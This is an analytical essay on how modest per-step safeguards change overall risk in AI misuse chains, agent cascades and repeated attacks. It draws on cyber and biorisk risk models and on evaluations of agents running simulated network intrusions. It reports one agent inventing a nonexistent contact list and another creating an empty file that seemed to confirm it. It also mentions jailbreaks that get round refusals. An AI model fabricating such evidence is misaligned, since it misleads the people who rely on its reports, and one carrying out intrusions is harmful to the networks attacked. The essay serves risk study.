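# How weak safety interventions affect system-level outcomes when failures cascade

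## What counts as a weak intervention and a system-level outcome

A weak intervention is a safeguard that lowers the probability of failure or misuse at one step of a system by a modest fraction. Examples include a filter that stops one in five harmful requests and an automatic check that catches one in five wrong figures before they reach a company's accounts. Engineers can often measure such an effect at the step itself, but the people affected by the system usually want to know about system-level outcomes: whether the system will produce a serious accident, how many it will produce, and how bad the worst will be. The effect of a weak intervention on these outcomes depends on how the steps connect.

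We use a 20% cut in the chance of each individual failure as the standard and apply it to two hypothetical systems. In the first, someone trying to misuse an AI service has to get past ten independent checks, any of which can stop the attempt. If a safeguard lowers the chance of getting past each check by 20%, the chance of getting past all ten falls to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of its former value, which prevents nearly nine-tenths of the harm. In the second, a company runs 1,000 automated purchasing jobs a month, each with a 1% chance of producing a wrong order. Cutting the risk per job by 20%, to 0.8%, lowers the chance of at least one wrong order in a month only from 99.996% to 99.97%.

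### Steps, chains and cascades

Many of these systems consist of AI agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) uses "agent" to mean a large language model (a program trained on text to produce text) inside software that runs a loop. The model plans how to make progress on a task, acts through tools such as a web browser or a database, observes the result, and plans again. When agents work together, the output of one becomes the input of another.

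Per-step risk is the probability that one step, attempt or contact goes wrong or lets misuse through. Suppose an agent turns documents that customers submit into structured records and enters a wrong amount on 5 documents in 100, so its per-step risk is 5%. A check that rejects implausible amounts and catches one error in five lowers the risk to 4%, which makes it a weak intervention of the standard size. The analyst's choice of what to count as a step matters because an agent may call its tools fifty times in one task, and a 20% cut in the risk of each call is not the same as a 20% cut in the risk of the task.

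A misuse chain is a sequence of steps that a person misusing AI must complete to cause harm. For example, someone using an agent to defraud a company might need it to find out who approves payments and then write a message that passes for a supplier's. They would also have to get the payment through the bank's checks. The fraud fails if any of these steps fails.

In a cascade, one failure causes further failures elsewhere in the system. The seed is the first failure, which no earlier failure caused. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and a file system. The seed occurred in mid-2025, when four agents were organising an event and one of them, OpenAI's o3, referred to a nonexistent contact list of 93 people. Another agent, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, was asked to look up the list and created an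 empty file with a matching name. From then on, every agent that came across the file treated it as evidence that the list was real. The four agents searched for four days, although humans repeatedly told them there was nothing to find.

A cascade therefore involves at least two per-step risks: the chance that a seed occurs and the chance that a failure passes from one agent to the next. A safeguard that makes seeds 20% rarer reduces the number of cascades by 20% but does not change the size of each one. Only a safeguard that makes failures less likely to spread between agents, or stops a cascade after it starts, can make a cascade smaller.

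### Why the next agent accepts the error

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) argues that errors usually persist as they pass through a sequence of agents, even though each agent has a chance to notice them. The report, from the Gradient Institute, covers systems in which one organisation controls every agent. A language-model agent typically takes a strange number as a valid premise and builds on it, whereas a human colleague may query it.

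Their example is a hypothetical manufacturer with four agents. The forecasting agent handles complicated market data well but misreads a bar chart, reading 10.5K units as 105K. The procurement agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, the planning agent rearranges the factory for that volume, and the logistics agent books trucks and warehouses in three states. These three agents do their jobs correctly given the figure they received, so evaluating them one at a time would find nothing wrong.

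In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues name several conditions that make this more likely. Agents that pass free text to each other can express an error in many ways that look valid. Often no agent compares the final result with what the user asked for. Agents that run on the same underlying model tend to have the same blind spots, so one is unlikely to catch another's mistake. The report also cites a study by A. Barrak of a pipeline with a planner, an executor and a critic. Barrak found that a flawed plan at the first step was the largest single predictor of failure, and that the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them.

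That is only one pipeline design, and the rest of the case is largely argued from how language models behave. It is also uncertain how widely the case applies. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, they found that few were deliberately building systems of connected agents. The main exception was coding tools. Many of the customer-facing systems had only one agent active at a time, and that agent received the full original request, which leaves less room for an error to grow between stages.

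### Three outcomes that come apart

In the purchasing company above, the safeguard barely changes the chance of at least one wrong order in a month. But it reduces the expected number of wrong orders by 20%, from 10 to 8, which matters to a manager who pays for each mistake.

The third outcome is the size of the largest failure, and to work it out one has to assume something about sizes. Let each wrong order cost between nothing and $1 million, with every amount equally likely. Among *n* such losses the largest is on average *n*/(*n* + 1) of a million. With exactly ten errors that comes to about $909,000, and with eight to about $889,000. The worst loss of the month shrinks by roughly 2%. (It would shrink by somewhat more if losses had no ceiling.)

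A different safeguard, a hard cap, trims any single order so that it can lose no more than $100,000. The agents make as many mistakes as before.

| Outcome over one month | No safeguard | Risk per job cut by 20% | Cap of $100,000 per order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one wrong order | 99.996% | 99.97% | 99.996% |
| Expected number of wrong orders | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Average size of the largest loss | $909,000 | $889,000 | $100,000 |

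The two columns on the right roughly match Reid and colleagues' distinction between prevention controls, which make failures less frequent, and recovery controls, which limit the consequences once a failure has started. A company would see no benefit from the cap if it reported only the number of incidents, and hardly any benefit from the 20% cut if it looked only at its worst month.

The first outcome also depends on what counts as serious. If only losses above $900,000 count, one wrong order in ten qualifies, and the risk per job is 0.1%. The chance of at least one serious loss in a month is then about 63%, and the 20% cut lowers it to about 55%. Changing the threshold has turned an effect too small to notice into a moderate one, even though the safeguard and the system are the same. A claim that a safeguard "does not change the chance of a serious accident" therefore means little until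 the threshold is known.

### Elasticity

Elasticity measures how strongly an outcome responds to per-step risk. It is the percentage change in the outcome for each one percent change in per-step risk. For an outcome *Y* and a per-step risk *p*, and for small changes in both,

*E* = (Δ*Y* / *Y*) ÷ (Δ*p* / *p*).

The simplest case is a single step with nothing after it. The agent that enters amounts from documents has a per-step risk of 5%. If the outcome is the chance that a given record is wrong, that is also 5%. The range check lowers both to 4%, a 20% reduction in each, so the elasticity is 20 divided by 20, or 1. This means the outcome improves by the same percentage as the step. An elasticity above 1 means the outcome improves by a larger percentage than the step, and an elasticity below 1 means it improves by a smaller one.

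A 20% cut is too large to simply multiply by the elasticity when the elasticity is far from 1. For the misuser who faces ten checks, the elasticity is 10, so multiplying would give an impossible 200% reduction. If the elasticity stays constant over the whole range of the cut, the new outcome is the old one multiplied by 0.8 to the power *E*. This leaves 80% of the old outcome for *E* = 1, the 11% found earlier for *E* = 10, and no change for *E* = 0.

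The purchasing company has a different elasticity for each outcome. Over the 20% cut, it is 1 for the expected number of wrong orders, about 0.1 for the size of the largest loss, and about 0.001 for the chance of at least one wrong order. Elasticity can also change with *p*. In some systems it is small over most of the range of *p* and very large in a narrow band, so measuring it at one level of risk is a poor way to predict it at another.

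### Where these ideas come from

Researchers were studying how small failures become large industrial accidents well before there were AI agents. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his explanation after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In *Normal Accidents* (1999, first published in 1984), he argued that a major accident becomes almost inevitable over time in a system with two properties. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts affect each other in sequences that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or understand at once. The second is tight coupling, which means that a change in one part quickly alters the state of others. Perrow held that added safety measures cannot remove the danger, because they make the system more complex. On that view, a weak intervention has an elasticity of about zero in the long run and might even do harm.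 For example, in 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed in the Fermi reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept Perrow's two properties but reject his conclusion. They point out that he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which does add complexity. Designers can also reduce coupling. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors with limited handoffs between them and keeps aircraft far enough apart that a controller's mistake can be corrected in time. Their position seems stronger than Perrow's. The Fermi accident is evidence that a safeguard can create a new risk at another step. That is a reason to look for such risks, but it does not show that safeguards in general achieve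 nothing.

In *Human error*, the psychologist James Reason (2000) gave the best-known picture of layered defence, comparing defences to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, but harm occurs when holes in many slices briefly line up and a hazard passes through them all. Some holes come from active failures, which are slips and violations by people in direct contact with the system. Others come from latent conditions, which are decisions by designers and managers that may lie dormant for years. In this picture, a weak intervention makes the holes in a slice a little smaller. Reason attached no probabilities to the picture. Multiplying the chances of a hazard passing each slice gives its chance of passing them all only if the holes move independently, and a latent condition such as chronic understaffing can open holes in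 several slices together.

Network models made it possible to calculate how far a failure would spread, which neither Perrow nor Reason had offered a way to do. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) tries to explain cascades that are large but rare and start from small shocks. In the model, each member of a network switches state once the share of its neighbours that have switched exceeds a threshold. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), a review, gives the condition for the simplest version: large cascades can occur only if the average number of connections lies between 1 and one divided by the threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, that means between 1 and 5. With fewer connections the network is too fragmented for a failure to travel far, and with more, a single failed neighbour is too small a share of the total to make a member switch. An extension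 of Watts's model, *On Watts' Cascade Model with Random Link Weights* (2012), proves how sharp such a boundary is in a very large network. A single random seed is certain to reach only a vanishing fraction of members on one side of it, but has a real chance of reaching a substantial fraction on the other. A safeguard that moves a system across the boundary changes the size of the largest failure far out of proportion to the cut in risk.

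Together, these traditions cover the main ways steps connect to outcomes. In a misuse chain, every step must succeed, so reductions in the chance of success at several steps multiply. In a long task or a long series of attempts, one failure is enough to cause the bad outcome, and lowering the risk at each step still leaves many chances for it. Where failures cause further failures, the outcome depends on whether the reproduction number, the average number of further failures each one causes, is above or below one. In an overload, work moves from failed parts to those still running, which may then fail under the extra load. In any of these cases, several safeguards can fail at once for the same reason, known as a common-cause failure, and leave the system with far less protection than it would have if they failed independently.

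## Misuse chains in which every step must succeed

To work out the chance that an attacker completes a misuse chain, write *s₁* for success at the first step, *s₂* for success at the second, and so on up to *sₙ*. The chance of passing the first two steps is the chance of passing the first, times the chance of passing the second among attackers who have already passed the first. Doing the same for every later step gives the product rule:

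*P*(success) = *P*(*s₁*) × *P*(*s₂* | *s₁*) × … × *P*(*sₙ* | *s₁*, …, *sₙ₋₁*),

where the vertical bar means "given". The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability and does not require the steps to be independent. It does require that each factor describe the attackers who actually get that far.

In the payment fraud from the previous section, the attacker gets one try at each of six steps, with success rates invented for this example. The attacker has to find out who approves payments (90%), deliver a plausible message to that person (80%) and persuade them to pay (25%). The payment then has to get past the company's own check (50%) and the bank's (50%), and the attacker has to move the money on before anyone recalls it (80%). Multiplying the six rates gives 3.6%, or 36 successful frauds in 1,000 attempts.

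A safeguard that cuts the chance of passing any one step by 20% also cuts the chance of completing the whole chain by 20%, from 3.6% to 2.88%. The elasticity is 1 for every step, because each step's chance enters the product once. Cutting all six chances together raises the elasticity to 6. A 20% cut to each then multiplies the total by 0.8⁶ (about 0.26), so successful frauds fall from 36 to about 9 per 1,000 attempts.

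Each additional safeguard removes the same share of the remaining frauds, so it prevents fewer than the one before. The first prevents about seven frauds per 1,000 attempts, and the sixth prevents a little over two. If the safeguards all cost the same, a defender may reasonably stop before covering every step.

### Which step has the most leverage

Evaluators often report a safeguard's effect in percentage points, and then the choice of step does matter. Reliability engineers use a measure called Birnbaum importance, which is how far the total moves when one step's probability moves and the others stay where they are. For a chain it is the derivative of the product:

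*Iᵢ* = ∂*P* / ∂*pᵢ* = *P* / *pᵢ*,

where *P* is the chance of completing the chain and *pᵢ* the chance of passing step *i*. This equals the product of all the other steps' chances. The smaller *pᵢ* is, the larger the importance, so a fixed reduction in percentage points does most at the step that is already hardest.

| Step | Chance of passing | Birnbaum importance | Chance of fraud after a 5-point cut at this step |
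|---|---|---|---|
| Find out who approves payments | 90% | 0.040 | 3.40% |
| Deliver a plausible message | 80% | 0.045 | 3.38% |
| Persuade the approver | 25% | 0.144 | 2.88% |
| Pass the company's check | 50% | 0.072 | 3.24% |
| Pass the bank's check | 50% | 0.072 | 3.24% |
| Move the money on | 80% | 0.045 | 3.38% |

If a safeguard stops an attacker at an easy step, that attacker would probably have failed at the hard step of persuading the approver anyway. Stopping someone who could have persuaded the approver is far more likely to prevent a fraud.

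Some of this leverage comes from measuring reductions in percentage points, though. Taking five points off a 25% chance of success stops one in five of the attackers who would have passed, while taking five points off a 90% chance stops one in eighteen. If the cost of a safeguard depends on the share of attackers it stops, the hardest step has no advantage.

The same arithmetic applies to improvements that help the attacker. If an AI system raises the chance of persuading the approver from 25% to 30%, the fraud becomes 20% more likely to succeed. Adding five points at the first step would make the fraud less than 6% more likely to succeed, because that step already has a high chance of success.

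### One step of a cyberattack

Researchers at SaferAI and their collaborators published three studies in 2025 that quantified chains of this kind. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, March 2025) was the earliest and examined a single step. In its scenario, a criminal group breaks into an S&P 500 company to steal data or money. The scenario combines three quantities (the number of such groups, the attempts each makes in a year, and the damage from a successful attack) with three probabilities of passing a step. The researchers asked experts about one of these probabilities, the chance that the group manages to create and deploy its malware. Professional forecasters in another study had estimated this chance at 25% without AI.

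Scores on Cybench, a benchmark of 40 security puzzles, represented the level of AI assistance. The benchmark records how long the fastest human team took to solve each puzzle. The experts considered five puzzles, with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, they estimated the group's chance of success with help from a model that could solve that puzzle but nothing harder. They estimated 30–35% with the models of early 2025 and 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles.

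Under the product rule, if nothing else in the chain changes, the overall success rate rises by the same proportion as the success rate at this step. Successful attacks become 20–40% more common with the models of early 2025 and 60–160% more common with the stronger one. A weak intervention of the standard size at this step would lower its success rate from 30–35% to 24–28% with the early 2025 models, roughly cancelling their assistance. With the stronger model, the step's success rate would still be 32–52%, well above the original 25%.

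The evidence behind these figures is thin. Only seven experts answered every question in the two-hour workshop, and the researchers dropped two of them for misreading the exercise. The experts had worked in two groups, which disagreed. On the fourth puzzle, the final answers in one group were 55–60%, while both remaining experts in the other said 33%. The more worried group thought many criminals lack technical skill and would gain a great deal from a model that had it. The other group thought real malware development is messier than the puzzles, so a model that solves them might add little to it. Because every step must succeed, this nearly twofold disagreement changes the estimate for the whole attack by the same factor if the other estimates are held fixed.

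Murray and colleagues also told the experts to assume that the group could get at the model's capabilities, for instance by getting around its refusals. The estimates therefore leave out the AI company's own safeguards. If a safeguard kept one group in five from using the model, multiplying the estimates by 0.8 would overstate its effect. The blocked groups could still try without the model, so the safeguard could not reduce the risk below its level without AI. If the chance of success is 25% without the model and 35% with it, the average becomes 0.8 × 35% + 0.2 × 25%, or 33%, a cut of 6%. At the 65% estimate, the average becomes 57%, a cut of 12%. A safeguard on access to a model therefore has an elasticity of about 0.3 when the model helps a little and about 0.6 when it helps a lot.

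### Whole attacks, from first step to damage

The later studies extended the method to complete chains. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, define risk as the frequency of attempts, times the chance that the whole sequence succeeds, times the harm when it does. For misuse, they split the frequency into the number of attackers and the attempts each makes per year. They limit the method to risks with a definite sequence of events and do not claim it works for diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects, such as labour market disruption.

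Much of their guidance concerns what should count as a step. They split a step until an expert can estimate each part, but they leave out anything that helps the attacker without being required, and any step that would fail in the same way as an earlier one. They stop splitting where data exist for a step's result but not for the mechanisms behind it. If the parts are too small, each expert may imagine a different way of carrying them out, and the product of their estimates may not describe any attack that could really happen. Small errors also compound, so underestimating each of six probabilities by 10% makes their product 47% too low.

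Murray and colleagues tested whether their reviewers would notice bad inputs by planting three false probabilities among twelve sent to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one reviewer, and the estimates described attacks without AI, for which historical records exist.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, ranging from an amateur sending fraudulent invoices to a leading state stealing weapons designs. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 tactics. A scenario includes a tactic only if failing at it would make the whole attack fail. Some tactics are divided into techniques. If the attacker needs every technique, their chances of success multiply. If any one is enough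 and the attacker can attempt them all, the chance of success is higher than for the best technique alone.

Experts estimated an attacker's chance of passing each step given success at the one before. These estimates are enough to apply the product rule, since an attacker who has passed step four must already have passed the first three. However, one attack may use the same tactic several times, and the experts had to combine all those uses into a single probability, which the researchers concede is hard to do.

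To model AI's effect, the researchers tied each uncertain factor to either Cybench or BountyBench, a benchmark of real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. They then compared scenarios in which AI gives attackers no real help, attackers have the best systems of October 2025, and AI can reliably complete every benchmark task. They did not ask for new estimates at steps where attackers already succeeded at least 85% of the time. The product rule supports this shortcut because raising one such step to 100% increases the total by at most 18%.

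Nine human experts each made 50 estimates per round for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. For the other scenarios, the researchers instructed a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different cybersecurity experts, and one human expert looked over the results.

### How the uncertainty multiplies

Each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay within that range. Murray and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to each set of answers. They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for every factor and multiplies the values together to show the spread of possible results.

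All the values in each run came from the same expert. This matters because someone who is pessimistic about one step is often pessimistic about the others. If one expert gives each of six steps a 60% chance of success and another gives each step 40%, their estimates of the chance that the whole chain succeeds are 4.7% and 0.4%, more than a tenfold difference. Picking a new expert at random for each step would mostly produce estimates between these two, making the experts appear to agree far more than they do.

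The simulation can only be as good as the ranges that go into it. An expert whose guess is far from everyone else's has reason to give a wide range, so the researchers measured, for each expert, the correlation between the width of the range and the guess's distance from the others. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38. Some of the experts were probably overconfident, in which case the true uncertainty is wider than the published one.

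The final output for each scenario is an expected annual loss in dollars. In seven of the nine, it was higher with the AI of October 2025 than without AI, and it rose the most for amateur invoice fraud. It rose again in the world where AI could do everything in the benchmarks. Expected losses fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts said this was because the tools of the time would hinder skilled attackers. But the researchers also found that the language model had given narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates, which by itself lowered the averages. The falls may therefore be due more to how the losses were estimated than to AI hindering attackers.

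Both humans and the language model estimated the ransomware scenario, so comparing their answers gives some idea of how far to trust the other estimates. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. When all the estimates were multiplied together, the increase in risk was in places more than ten times as large for the humans as for the model. This comparison supports the researchers' advice against using their exact figures for decisions.

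The direction of the results is more useful, particularly the finding that no single factor explained the increases. Depending on the scenario, AI brought in more attackers, made attacks more likely to succeed, or raised the damage per attack. A safeguard at one step affects only the chance of success, and a 25% rise in attempts is enough to cancel a 20% cut in that chance. The models leave out defenders' responses, so they cannot be used to estimate how often this would happen.

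### Steps that partly succeed

In all nine models, an attacker either passes a step or fails it. Murray and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since real attackers often partly succeed. An intruder may get into a network but leave traces that make a later step harder, or copy only some of the files they wanted. A chain of required steps also can't represent optional actions that improve an attacker's odds.

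Judging each step only by whether it succeeds understates weak interventions more than strong ones, because a modest safeguard often makes a step go worse without stopping it. Suppose a filter in an AI service never blocks a fraudster's message but makes it less convincing. The message is still delivered every time, so an evaluator who looks only at delivery sees no effect. The effect appears later, when fewer approvers believe the message. The researchers treat preparation this way in some scenarios, setting its chance of success at 100% and letting its quality change the chances of success at later steps.

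A chain model also places all the harm at the end. In one of the nine scenarios, criminals steal passwords and sell them, and most of the damage comes later, when a buyer uses the passwords in a separate attack. The researchers had to estimate that second attack much more roughly than the first. They suggest linking the models in future so that the end of one chain becomes the start of another.

### Forecasts of biological risk

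Experts can also estimate the outcome of a chain without estimating each step. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the chance of such an epidemic in 2028 at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

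The median expert in the study put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to complete a demanding laboratory task. That estimate fell to 0.4% if two sets of safeguards were also in place. In the first, AI companies would keep their most capable models closed and protect them against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals. In the second, major economies would require companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders.

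The experts forecast that the safeguards would leave 32% of the higher risk. Five weak interventions of the standard size, each at a separate step, would leave about the same share, 33%, if their effects multiply. Nobody has measured how much the safeguards reduce the risk, and the experts did not build their forecast up from individual steps.

Most participants also expected AI to reach the troubleshooting level only after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched a top team by April 2025.

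A later survey from the same institute lets us estimate how much of the risk depends on one part of the chain. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and experts about a randomised trial run by a nonprofit, Active Site. In the trial, 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks, some using only the internet and others also using language models from mid-2025. The median respondent expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the group with language models to finish the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among respondents who answered again after seeing the results, the median estimated probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

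That is hard to reconcile with the 1.5% in the earlier study, because AI had by then met the condition on which that estimate depended. The two surveys asked different people and defined the event slightly differently, so the gap may not mean much. Experts may also worry less about a high score on a written test once they have seen novices work in a laboratory.

Parry and colleagues then asked respondents for their forecast if a future trial found that language models made novices five times as likely to succeed. The median rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If every route to an outbreak depended on a novice's laboratory skill, the product rule would have given a fivefold rise. One possible explanation for the smaller rise is that only about a third of the original risk depends on that skill. The question covered accidents as well as deliberate releases, and some of the people who might cause either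 are already skilled.

On that reading, a safeguard that cut novices' success by 20% would at first lower the total risk by about 7%. After novices' success rose fivefold, the same safeguard would lower the total risk by about 14%, because more of the risk would then depend on the step it guards. These figures mean less if the respondents doubted that the trial is strong evidence about real attackers, which they may have.

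### When the multiplication fails

The fall to 26% in the fraud example depends on the attacker having only one try at each step and no alternative route. With ten independent tries at persuading an approver, the attacker's 25% chance of success becomes 94%, and cutting the chance per try by a fifth, to 20%, lowers that only to 89%. Better checks on bank transfers achieve little if the fraudster can ask for gift cards instead.

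The remaining condition, that the analyst accounts correctly for the dependence between steps, is easier to overlook. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and pass each step 80% of the time, while the other half pass each step 20% of the time. An analyst who tests each of six steps on a fresh group of attackers will find a 50% pass rate every time, and multiplying these rates gives a 1.6% chance of passing all six. The true chance is 13%, about eight times as high, because the attackers who reach the later steps are mostly the skilled ones. The pass rate among those who reach the second step is 68%, and it keeps rising at later steps. Multiplying the pass rates gives the correct result only if each rate is measured among attackers who passed all the earlier steps.

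The combined effect of several safeguards depends on whether they stop the same attackers. If six safeguards each stop 20% of the attackers who get past the previous ones, 26% of the frauds that would otherwise have succeeded still do. But if all six stop the same people, such as those who write clumsy messages, the first safeguard removes them and the other five stop nobody else. Then 80% of those frauds still succeed, even though each safeguard would show a 20% cut when tested separately.

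## Many attempts and long tasks, where one failure is enough

In many systems, unlike in a misuse chain, one safety failure across many attempts is enough to cause harm. An AI service may answer millions of requests, and any one answer could give someone dangerous instructions. An attacker may also be able to repeat a step until it works.

Let each try lead to a serious event with probability *p*, independently of the others. One try passes without an event with probability 1 − *p*, and *N* tries in a row do so with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The chance of at least one event is what remains:

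*P*(at least one) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

The table shows what happens when a weak intervention of the standard size lowers *p* from 0.001 to 0.0008.

| Number of tries | Expected number of events | Chance of at least one event | Relative fall in that chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 → 0.08 | 9.5% → 7.7% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 1 → 0.8 | 63% → 55% | 13% |
| 3,000 | 3 → 2.4 | 95% → 91% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 10 → 8 | 99.995% → 99.97% | 0.03% |

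With 100 tries, there is rarely more than one event, so preventing one usually leaves none. With 10,000 tries, as with the purchasing company's wrong orders, an average of eight events still remain. The chance of at least one event is then so close to 100% that a modest change in *p* hardly moves it. For small *p*, the elasticity of this chance with respect to *p* is approximately *m*/(*e*ᵐ − 1), where *m* = *Np* is the expected number of events. The elasticity is 0.95 when *m* is 0.1, 0.58 when *m* is 1, and less than 0.001 when *m* is 10.

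Saturation also changes how much each added safeguard helps. In the payment fraud example, each additional safeguard prevented fewer frauds than the one before, but here a later safeguard can lower the chance of failure more than the first. Starting from ten expected events, the first safeguard that cuts the expected number by 20% lowers the chance of at least one event by 0.03 percentage points. If the effects multiply, the twelfth such safeguard lowers it by 8 points, from 58% to 50%. A defender who tested the safeguards one at a time and dropped any that made no visible difference to this chance would drop them all.

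The first cut does delay the event somewhat. The average number of tries up to the first event, 1/*p*, rises from 1,000 to 1,250. For a service that handles a billion requests a day with a one-in-a-billion risk per request, the first event would come after 30 hours on average instead of 24. A 25% rise in traffic would bring the average back to 24 hours.

### Predicting failures too rare to appear in tests

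A developer needs an estimate of *p* to know whether a system is near saturation, but ordinary tests are too small to estimate *p* when the behaviour is rare. If one request in 1,000 produces a dangerous answer, a test of 1,000 requests still has a 37% chance of producing none.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test query by measuring its elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A model's output is partly random, so it may refuse a request once and comply when someone sends the same words again. The researchers measure this probability for 100 to 1,000 queries and keep the ten highest values.

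They then convert each value *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score should fall roughly along a straight line. The researchers fit the line to the ten points and extend it to queries so rare that the test contained none. From the extended curve they draw a probability for each of *n* future queries and calculate

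1 − (1 − *p₁*)(1 − *p₂*) … (1 − *pₙ*),

which is the earlier formula with a different risk for each try.

To check the forecasts, the researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and measured how Claude models responded. Their forecast of the single most dangerous query was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. When they used 900 queries to forecast results for 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were that close. Their forecasts of the chance of at least one harmful answer, based on 1,000 queries, were off by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with about 300 for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the queries.

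Accuracy to within a factor of 20 is good for events that never appeared in the test, but it is too coarse to show what a weak intervention would achieve. If the forecast is 5%, the true chance could be 0.25% or close to certainty. Cutting the failure rate per attempt by 20% removes nearly a fifth of the risk in the first case and almost none in the second. Jones and colleagues also extended their forecasts by at most three orders of magnitude, and they assumed that future queries would resemble the test queries, which would not hold if attackers learned from refusals.

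The method can also show where the risk is concentrated. If ten of 10,000 queries each have a 10% chance of producing a harmful answer and the rest have none, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 65%. Cutting every query's risk by 20% lowers it to 57%, while a filter that blocks five of the ten risky queries lowers it to 41%, although it affects only one query in 2,000. Such a filter would probably appear to do nothing if it were tested on a random sample of queries.

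### Repeating a simulated attack

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how often AI agents complete a whole cyberattack when they try it repeatedly. Its test range "The Last Ones" simulates a company network in which an agent has to complete 32 steps. These run from reconnaissance through stolen credentials to copying data out of a protected database, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours.

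In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the full attack. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. A month later, a newer version finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The newer version was also the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

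If the attacker can start again after a failed run, a 30% success rate means much less protection than the 70% failure rate may suggest. The next table applies the formula to both results on "The Last Ones" and to a hypothetical safeguard that cuts the chance of success per run by 20%.

| Runs the attacker can make | 30% per run | Cut to 24% | 60% per run | Cut to 48% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 24% | 60% | 48% |
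| 3 | 66% | 56% | 94% | 86% |
| 5 | 83% | 75% | 99% | 96% |
| 10 | 97% | 94% | 99.99% | 99.9% |

The safeguard is worth having against an attacker who can make only one or two runs. After ten runs it has little effect, and the stronger model saturates sooner than the weaker one.

Ten runs are too few to estimate these rates precisely. With 3 successes in 10, a standard 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65%. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 2 out of 10 on the range, while AISI's later post reports 3 out of 10. That difference could easily be due to chance.

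The table also assumes that runs are independent and have the same odds. That is reasonable for one fixed network, but not for an attacker facing a network whose weaknesses are unknown. Evidence on this comes from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

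If the mixed tasks are coin flips, the average success rate is 50%, and the formula predicts that ten tries would solve 99.9% of tasks. The actual figure would be about 67%, and more tries would hardly raise it, because retries don't help with the third of tasks that GPT-5 always fails. If network attacks behave the same way, lowering the agent's success per run by 20% would barely change the share of networks that are eventually breached. Closing the one flaw that an attack on a particular network depends on would protect that network however many times the agent tried.

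### Tasks with many steps

The formula for at least one event also applies to a long task. If an agent makes fifty tool calls, each with a 1% chance of an unrecoverable error, it has a 39% chance of failing the task. Cutting the risk per call by 20%, to 0.8%, lowers the chance of failure to 33%. That is a reduction of about 16%, so most of the improvement per call carries over to the task.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model for tasks of any length. It measures length by the time a human would need and assumes that the agent has the same chance of failing in every human-minute, provided it has not failed already. This chance is called the hazard. With a constant hazard, success falls by half over each further stretch of the same length:

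*S*(*t*) = 0.5^(*t*/*h*),

where *S*(*t*) is the chance of completing a task of length *t* and *h* is the half-life. METR calls *h* the 50% time horizon, the length of task on which an agent succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's.

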